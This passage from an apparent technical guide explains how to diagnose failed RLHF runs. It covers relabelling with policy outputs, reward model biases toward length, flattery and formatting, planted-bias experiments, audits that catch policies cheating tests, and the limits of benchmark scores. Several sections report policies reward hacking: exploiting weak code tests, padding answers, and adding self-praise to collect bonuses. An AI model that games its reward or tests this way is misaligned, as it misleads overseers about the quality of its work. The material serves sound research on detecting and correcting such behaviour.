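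A team with a failed run can use a similar design to test whether mismatched data was the cause. The team labels equal numbers of new pairs from the failed policy and from the starting model, adds each set to a separate copy of the old data, and trains a reward model on each copy. If only the reward model trained with the failed policy's pairs produces a good run, and this holds across several seeds, the original reward model lacked the right data. If both reward models produce good runs, adding more labels may have been enough to fix the problem, whichever model the pairs came from.

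The new pairs should come from several checkpoints. RLHF narrows the range of responses a policy gives, so Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several checkpoints at once to keep the data varied.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of using comparisons of the policy's own outputs over four rounds of relabelling and training. The policies were small, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones.

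Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. For a team repairing a failed run, this suggests keeping the old labels but discarding the overoptimised policy.

### Updating the reward model during training

A team can collect labels during training instead of relabelling between runs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the policy generated 16 responses and the system selected one pair of them for labelling. The system then updated the reward model with the new labels before updating the policy.

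With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method's best version matched a conventional run with 200,000. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, supplied the labels and also judged the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently the method learns that reward model's preferences, but can't reveal a fault in them.

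Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which changes the optimiser rather than the reward model. A collapse during a run with fresh labels is therefore not necessarily the reward model's fault.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old ones. When they retrain the reward model, each old pair counts more if the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write its responses:

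weight = [π(chosen | x) × π(rejected | x)] / [π₀(chosen | x) × π₀(rejected | x)]

On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. But the method also changes the KL penalty so that it keeps the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original starting model. In a single-seed comparison, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of that gain therefore came without changing the reward model.

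Raw weights of this kind can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to make them more equal. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would then count at most about 10% more. Because the weights are so nearly equal, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gain came from the reweighting.

Other methods update the reward model on the policy's new responses without asking people about them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores as feedback, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) forms new preference pairs from the policy's responses at every step. These updates may help the reward model adapt as the policy changes, but they add no new evidence about what people prefer. If the reward model has started to score flattery too highly, training it on its own scores will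 not correct that error.

A team also can't assume that another language model will provide good labels. When Kutalev and Markoff tried to automate labelling with their own 29-billion-parameter model and GPT-4, the automatic labels matched human ones only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but before relying on their labels, a team should compare them with human labels on responses from its own policy.

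### Spending a limited labelling budget

Some labels are much more useful than others. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to their reward model, each making its own prediction, and chose to label the pair of responses on which these predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment about water intake, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would have taught the reward model almost nothing.

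The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking high scores that other checks don't support, as well as changes in the overall distribution of scores, during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to flag responses that are probably exploiting the reward model.

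Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied where a limited number of checks has the most effect on training. Their policies wrote code or solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat a basic test, while a stricter test took too many resources to run on every response. They trained with GRPO, which gives an undetected cheat more influence when few of the other responses to the same prompt pass. In a group of 16 with two possible rewards, a response that passes alone gets an advantage of 3.75, compared with about 0.56 for each passing response if 12 pass.

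Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first and penalised any cheats they found. On the coding task, this nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks. On the arithmetic task, the targeted method used 28% as many strict checks as a full audit, and its held-out accuracy was within about two points of the full audit's.

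The closest equivalent in RLHF would be to ask people to judge responses that score far above other responses to the same prompt. The analogy is imperfect because Li and colleagues' strict tests were programs they assumed to be reliable, while human judgements are noisier.

Labeling suspicious pairs helps a team find and correct the reward model's faults, but accuracy measured only on those pairs may be much lower than accuracy on typical responses. Part of the labeling budget should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs, and the accuracy and calibration figures should come from those pairs alone.

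## Testing which features the reward model pays for

An audit of the policy's own outputs shows which responses the reward model scores wrongly. To repair the reward model or its training data, the team also needs to know which features raised those responses' scores. These might be length, formatting, flattery, or a surface cue nobody has thought to check. The most direct test is to change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes more than people's preferences do.

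### How a small bias becomes a large habit

A bias too small to notice in a reward model's accuracy can still change the policy greatly. Suppose a starting model writes 8% of its responses as lists, and the reward model scores a list 0.24 points above equally good prose. On a single pair, that gap predicts only that 56% of people will prefer the list. But under the ideal-optimiser formula with β at 0.1, the policy would write lists about half the time, which is the rate Eisenstein and colleagues saw in several of their policies. With a gap of 0.5 points, it would write them 93% of the time.

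*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of a reward model's training data gave it a significant formatting bias. Best-of-n and an iterative form of DPO both exploited biases of this kind, since changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its content.

### Changing one feature at a time

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of padding. A user says that a model's accuracy was 68% and should be around 70% after an update, give or take 2 points, then asks what to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy," and the padded answer adds a second sentence that restates it.

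Suppose a reward model scores the plain answer 1.0 and the padded one 1.6. The gap of 0.6 predicts that about 65% of people will prefer the padded answer. If only 30% do, the reward model overrates padding. A 30% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the padded answer scores about 1.45 points too high relative to the plain one.

One pair is weak evidence, so the team repeats the test on a hundred or more prompts and compares the average predicted preference with the observed one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a test of this kind for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting may also make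 other changes, such as tidier grammar, and this way both versions have them.

For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs. The researchers tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges, counting how often each model preferred the exaggerated version and how often it disagreed with the human majority. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs.

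The test needs both the overall rate at which people and the reward model each prefer flattering responses and the rate at which they disagree on individual pairs. The reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on a substantial share of the pairs. If people and a reward model each prefer the flattering version half the time, but their choices are independent, their overall rates match and they disagree on about half the pairs.

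The test also works in the other direction: improve a response slightly, and check that its score rises. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make minimal edits that improved summaries, then showed the before and after versions to other people and to their reward models. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as people overall, but much worse when the improvement made the summary shorter:

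| Edits | Reward model preferred the improved version | People preferred the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Improving edits that shortened the summary | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The top row alone would have suggested that nothing was wrong, and so would another of the paper's probes, in which the reward model scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time. People favored the shortening edits less often than edits in general, by about 8 points, but the reward model's drop was about 20 points, so only part of its preference for length matches theirs.

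### How much of RLHF's gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of a policy's rising reward came from longer answers. They sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared each bin's average reward before and after PPO. The averages rise if the policy has learned to write better answers of a given length, but stay the same if it has only learned to write longer ones, which moves its responses into higher-scoring bins.

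They ran PPO on three sets of preference data, using 7-billion-parameter models. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored everything except length, peaking at a target of between 120 and 250 tokens:

| Preference data | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate against the starting model, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
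|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD conversations (machine-generated labels) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because output lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped on WebGPT, so few length bins contained many outputs from both. A stronger KL penalty increased the overlap and raised the figure to 15%, but the total gain in reward was only a quarter as large.

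The win rates come from language models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favour longer answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only policy did, yet these answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to be more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's win rates on those datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

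Much of the extra length on WebGPT seems not to have improved the answers. Rescaling the rewards during PPO produced answers averaging 128 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated judges rated the two sets about equally.

Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, they balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length, much as Kutalev and Markoff concluded about theirs. Balancing didn't always remove the bias. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62.

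Length mattered less in Stiennon and colleagues' work, where people judged the summaries. It explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy and the supervised model. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones by roughly 5 points, to about 65%. The task left less room for padding because the team kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

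The binning analysis needs no new labels, so any team with saved responses and scores can run it on a failed run.

### Cues that people value too

A reward model is at fault if it rewards length more than people's preferences justify. A correlation between score and length is not enough to show this fault, because longer answers are often more informative. A reward model that didn't reflect that would predict people's preferences badly.

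In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time. People must usually have preferred it too, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, fewer than for any other feature. Without that comparison, the 89.5% would look like an extreme bias. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

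For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The training data favoured jargon only weakly. When just one of the two responses contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time.

Flattery was a bigger problem for the general-purpose language models than for the reward models. The language models preferred the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Every prompt contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so that the response had something to agree with. A team that uses a language model as its judge should run this test on the judge too.

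If people favor a cue as strongly as the reward model rewards it, and the developers still object to it, the labels are at fault. Users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o update seems to have been an example of this.

People's preference for a feature can also depend on how much of it a response has and on the kind of prompt. They may prefer 200 words to 100 but not 600 to 300, or want a list for a recipe but not for a letter of condolence. The pairs should therefore vary the feature up to the level the policy has reached, and the team should look at the results separately for each kind of prompt.

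Newer reward models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found biases involving answer order and the styles of particular language models.

### Testing for loss of confidence

A reward model may also become unreliable when text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal statistical test for this. The test takes pairs in which the better response is known and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in that response. It then alters the text in one way, recalculates the confidence, and records the drop for each pair.

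If the alteration makes no systematic difference, rises and drops in score should balance out. The researchers test this by repeatedly flipping the signs of the recorded changes at random and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 repetitions, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Dividing the average drop by the standard deviation of the changes gives an effect size, which distinguishes serious weaknesses from those that are only detectable.

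Zang and colleagues tested ten alterations. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining the last three. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so they corrected for multiple testing. On chat prompts, they report weaknesses in 21 of the 26 reward models they audited. Substituting synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, while adding length did so for only four.

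That last result doesn't show that the other 22 are free of length bias, because a simple bonus for length cancels out when both responses in a pair grow longer. This kind of test shows whether a ranking holds when the style changes. Padding just one response shows how many points the padding is worth.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts what happens in training. They took five reward models that did well in the audit and five that did badly, and used PPO to train two policies with each, one normally and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The worse the reward model had done in the audit, the worse the policy trained with alterations did against the normal one, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

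This is good evidence that the audit predicts robustness to these alterations, but much weaker evidence that reward models with good audits train better policies in general, because each policy was compared only with its own twin. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably also made the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

### Searching for unknown cues

All of these tests require someone to name the feature first. He and colleagues trained a language model, which they call an explainer, to suggest features that nobody has listed. It reads two responses and proposes specific reasons why the reward model scored one higher than the other.

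Another language model then edits both responses to test each reason. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A reason passes only if both edits change the scores as predicted. He and colleagues trained the explainer to favour the kinds of reason that pass. On one reward model, this raised its success rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Even after training, about half of its plausible-sounding reasons failed, so the editing step is essential.

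From 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six likely biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details that the user had supplied
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last of these would be easy to miss, because admitting uncertainty usually looks like good practice. In He and colleagues' illustration, the answer about the updated model gains a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure that nothing in the question supports. The explainer also found features that do improve answers, such as responding directly and breaking a process into steps, so someone still has to decide which of its findings are faults.

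*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data for shortcuts instead. A language model proposes patterns simple enough to write as a line of code, such as a limit on length or a count of list items. Statistical tests then keep the patterns associated with the correct label in two separate parts of the data. The association is measured by an odds ratio, which is the odds of that label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

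On the benchmark RewardBench 2, this search found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals on safety prompts. That association may be appropriate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. On another part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features like length and formatting rather than particular words. On a third part, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

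This search shows which shortcuts are available in the data, but not which ones a reward model has learned, because it doesn't use a reward model. The difference can be large. In the paper's main experiments, which used text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in one dataset, then edited them out of the text to see whether predictions changed. One classifier relied on nine of the patterns and another on six. Neither relied on the pattern of absolute words such as "always" and "never", even though that pattern had an odds ratio of 10. A search like this is best used to list candidate features, which the team can then test by editing responses and scoring them with its own reward model.

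### Planting a bias on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's biases, so it is hard to say what an audit has missed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this difficulty by planting biases. One language model graded each response against a written rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the response had a chosen feature. The researchers could therefore track the rubric grade and the bonus separately.

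They planted four features, one at a time: particular words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. With one set of prompts about following instructions and another about health, this made eight runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy. Six of the runs exploited the bonus:

| Prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio with good answers, first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
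|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | not given | not exploited |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Format | not given | not exploited |

The odds ratio here compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers before exploitation began. Within each set of prompts, the policy found a feature later when it was rarer in good answers. A likely reason is that ordinary learning reinforces whatever appears in good answers, including irrelevant features, which gives some of them a head start.

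The researchers suspect that the two unexploited features appeared too rarely on those prompts for the policy to learn from the bonus, though it might have found them with longer training. Difficulty also matters. When asked directly for the planted format, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the run that did exploit the format, it spread more slowly than the other features did.

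Exploiting the planted bias hurt the policy's performance. After training on health prompts, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, down from 42.8 before training, while a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. General benchmarks showed this damage less reliably. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored higher than the unbiased one on Arena-Hard, a test of general ability, by 10.5 to 8.5.

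A bias in the reward model is not enough to explain a failed run, because the policy may never have exploited it. The team should also count how often the feature appears in each checkpoint's outputs. If the reward model scores flattery too highly but the policy flatters no more than the starting model did, something else caused the failure. The evidence that the bias caused the failure is much stronger if flattery rises just as the human win rate begins to fall.

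Planted biases can also test the audit. A team can add a few hundred biased pairs to a copy of its preference data, train a reward model on that copy, and ask colleagues who don't know about the change to look for faults. If they miss the planted bias, their failure to find other biases is weak evidence that none exist.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

One common remedy is to retrain the reward model on pairs in which the worse response has the surface cue. Bharadwaj et al. did this, and their reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. He et al. did the same for the six biases in RM-Mistral-7B, and its accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on targeting the biases.

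Other methods edit the reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, to find internal features that respond to formatting. Switching these features off raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads reward models. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward model's final layer to reduce several biases at once. It uses the responses and scores in each new dataset to choose which biases to reduce. This raised accuracy on the same kind of test by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models.

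Higher accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token it wrote. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds for each:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
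| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the policy became more confident and much less factually accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that checked only those would have judged the run a success. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so RLHF alone was not the cause.

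Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that penalising one surface cue leaves the policy free to earn reward from others. Hedging takes up words, and reward models tend to favour confidence, so a policy under pressure to be brief can gain reward by dropping its caveats. But the shift in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left less room to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

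Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't reveal this problem. Many corrections measure how strongly scores rise with some feature on those responses and then subtract that amount, so the bias necessarily disappears there. The policy then writes different responses, in which length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction with identical results on the fixed set can improve the policy, shift the bias or do harm, depending on the starting model. This holds even if the team knows the true quality of every response in the set.

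They also re-examined a published correction for length on five reward models. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to one benchmark's prompts. But RLHF depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction. In three of those four, the new bias was stronger than the old one.

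Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. Some may still have worked. The evidence for twelve included reports of better policies, but no measurements of whether other biases had grown.

To check a correction properly, the team should use the original and corrected reward models in best-of-n or short training runs, preferably from two different starting models, and compare the responses for quality, length, confidence and flattery. As in a swap test, the two reward models' scores should have the same spread. Liu, Miao and colleagues did part of this check for BIASREDUCER. They trained policies with an edited reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses less verbose and less sycophantic, with comparable quality. These checks can only detect shifts towards features the team measures, so it is worth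 repeating the search for unknown cues on the new policy's outputs.

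## What a benchmark score says about the run to come

After a failed run, people often cite the reward model's score on a public benchmark to defend it, and they may also cite the score to blame it. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses with known right answers. Scoring an average-sized reward model takes minutes and requires no policy training.

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. Above a moderate level, though, the score is a poor guide to how good the policy will be, and some of the highest-scoring reward models have produced some of the weakest policies.

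### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests people had typed into chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group has prompts with several right answers, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring red over green. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1 over the six groups but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

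*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same model. Picking the correct response out of 32 similar ones is closer to a reward model's job in RLHF than comparing two different models' answers.

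In the second part, many reward models picked worse responses to coding problems as the number of candidates grew, which is overoptimisation on a small scale. Scores also differ greatly between subjects. The reward model InternLM2-7B scored the correct response higher in 73% of maths pairs but only 44% of coding pairs.

To check which measurements predict a good policy, Frick and colleagues trained one language model with each of several reward models and had people vote on the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tended to produce worse policies. This evidence is unusually direct because people judged the policies, but it covers a small selection of reward models. According to Lai and colleagues, the training also used DPO on fixed data, so the reward models never scored outputs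 from a changing policy.

### Better at predicting best-of-n than PPO

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. RewardBench 2 used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models were right so often that the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation would probably be lower with a stronger model.

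Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested whether such gains carry over to PPO. They trained reward models of two sizes on either one preference dataset or a mixture of several, then used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward model | Score on the original RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy's average after PPO | Policy's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
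| 13B, one dataset | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, one dataset | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

All four runs succeeded, since each policy averaged above the starting model's 56.8. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the policy with the lowest average. The best-of-16 gains differed by up to 4.5 points and the PPO averages by only 1.2. Most of the best reward model's advantage came from maths.

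The average may understate the differences, because it includes tests of factual knowledge that preference training barely affects. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's, the policy trained with the 70B mixture model won 31.6% of the time and the other three each won about 26%. The ranking of the four reward models therefore depends on what the team wants from the policy.

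Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link in a simulation. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different shares of the labels randomly reversed. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs.

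For each combination, they compared two policies, one trained on the proxy and the other trained directly on the gold standard:

share of possible gain = (proxy-trained policy − starting model) / (gold-trained policy − starting model)

All three terms are average gold rewards. If the starting model averages 1, the proxy-trained policy 2 and the gold-trained policy 3, then training on the proxy achieved half the gain that training on the gold reward did.

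The correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak. A correlation of 0.64 means that accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in PPO results. That makes accuracy useful for choosing among many reward models but not for judging one run. The simulated reward models differed mainly in how many random mistakes their training labels contained. Real ones also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, so accuracy may predict even less about them.

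The kind of mistake matters because random errors alone can't make quality fall. Suppose that each proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Accuracy then determines how much of each extra point of proxy reward is real:

real share = cos²( π × accuracy )

The share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75%, and 79% at 85%. Under these assumptions, further optimisation always brings some real gain. Some of the simulated combinations behaved like this. In others with similar accuracy, the gold reward fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, so their errors can't have been independent noise.

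The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the results. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs that compared one of the best responses with a middling one. This makes sense because a policy that has improved will mostly write responses that are at least decent. Accuracy predicted the results less well when the test prompts were rewritten to differ from those used to evaluate the policy.

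Using responses from the policy's starting model, instead of from a range of other models, gave no consistent benefit. Auditing a reward model on the policy's own outputs could still help, because the audit looks for faults that appear once training is under way, and these responses all came from the model before training.

### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained policies to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. To get a range of accuracies, they trained the reward models for different numbers of steps. The relevance models' accuracy, for example, ranged from 49% to 69%.

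This is weak evidence for a general rule. The policies were T5 models, an older family, and the largest had fewer than a billion parameters. All the questions came from one dataset. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. The judges may also have shared mistakes with some of the moderately accurate models being tested.

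Training a reward model for longer can also change the spread of its scores, which affects how strongly it influences the policy's updates. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of longer training. The experiment does show that the reward model with the best test accuracy isn't always the best one for training a policy, but it gives a team no reason to prefer a less accurate one.

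### Where PPO results level off

The PPO experiments in RewardBench 2 cover a much wider range of scores. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and measured each trained policy's average score on nine standard tests. The policy started at 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 scores | Policy's average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
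|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent or good ones, from the policy's own model line and trained on matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three weak ones, otherwise similar | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 67.1, 65.8 | 57.0, 58.5 | 50.0, 49.2 |
| Three built on a different model | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 |

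(The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

Among the nine reward models in the top row, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce better policies. The correlation between score and policy average is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine points. Across all 17 reward models the correlation is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst one. That model scored 6.1, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it accounts for most of the apparent relationship. The team had deliberately trained its worst reward models on reversed preferences.

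The three reward models in the bottom row had more surprising results. They scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet one of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy comes from the same original Llama model but went through different post-training, so even a fairly closely related model was a poor match.

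The team also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. That doesn't fully explain the poor PPO results, because the same reward models worked well for selecting among the starting policy's responses. Another possible explanation is a difference in the spread of scores, which would change the effective strength of the KL penalty. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, but a change that small would not correct a large difference in spread.

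These experiments provide little evidence about late collapses. For each reward model, the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint from runs with several settings, so a policy that reached 60 and then fell to 40 would still count as 60. Two reward models with equal scores in the table could differ greatly in how long a team can safely train with them. The scores also came from standard tests rather than from people, so a policy that had become flattering or long-winded might not have scored lower.

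### When a perfect ranking teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives one reason why an accurate reward model can still produce poor training results. During RLHF, a response becomes more likely if its score is above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below. If the policy's usual responses all score nearly the same, none is far from the average, so the policy barely changes. Accuracy can be high even then, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

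The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt, weighted by how often the policy writes each response. A large score gap between a common response and one the policy almost never writes therefore adds very little to the variance.

Suppose that a policy can give only three responses to a prompt, and that two reward models score them as follows:

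| Response | True quality | Chance of the policy writing it | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1 | 30% | 1.00 | 1 |
| B, a mediocre answer | 0 | 69.9% | 0.98 | −1 |
| C, nonsense | −1 | 0.1% | −1.00 | 0 |

X ranks all three pairs correctly. Y places nonsense above the mediocre answer, so it gets only two of the three right.

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, called a logit, and a response's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, is

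change in a response's logit = probability × (score − average score)

The KL penalty has no effect on this first update, because the policy is still identical to the starting model.

With X, the average score is 0.984, so A's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.016, or about 0.005. After one such update to every logit, the chance of the good answer rises from 30.0% to 30.2%. With Y, the average is −0.399, so A's logit rises by 0.30 × 1.399, or about 0.42, and the chance of the good answer rises from 30.0% to 49.8%. Y's mistake does almost no harm at this stage because the policy rarely writes nonsense.

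The reward variance is about 0.004 with X and 0.84 with Y. Multiplying X's scores by 50 would separate A from B properly, but it would put nonsense 99 points below B. Teams often rescale scores to a standard spread over a whole dataset, but that doesn't guarantee a useful spread among the responses a particular policy tends to write.

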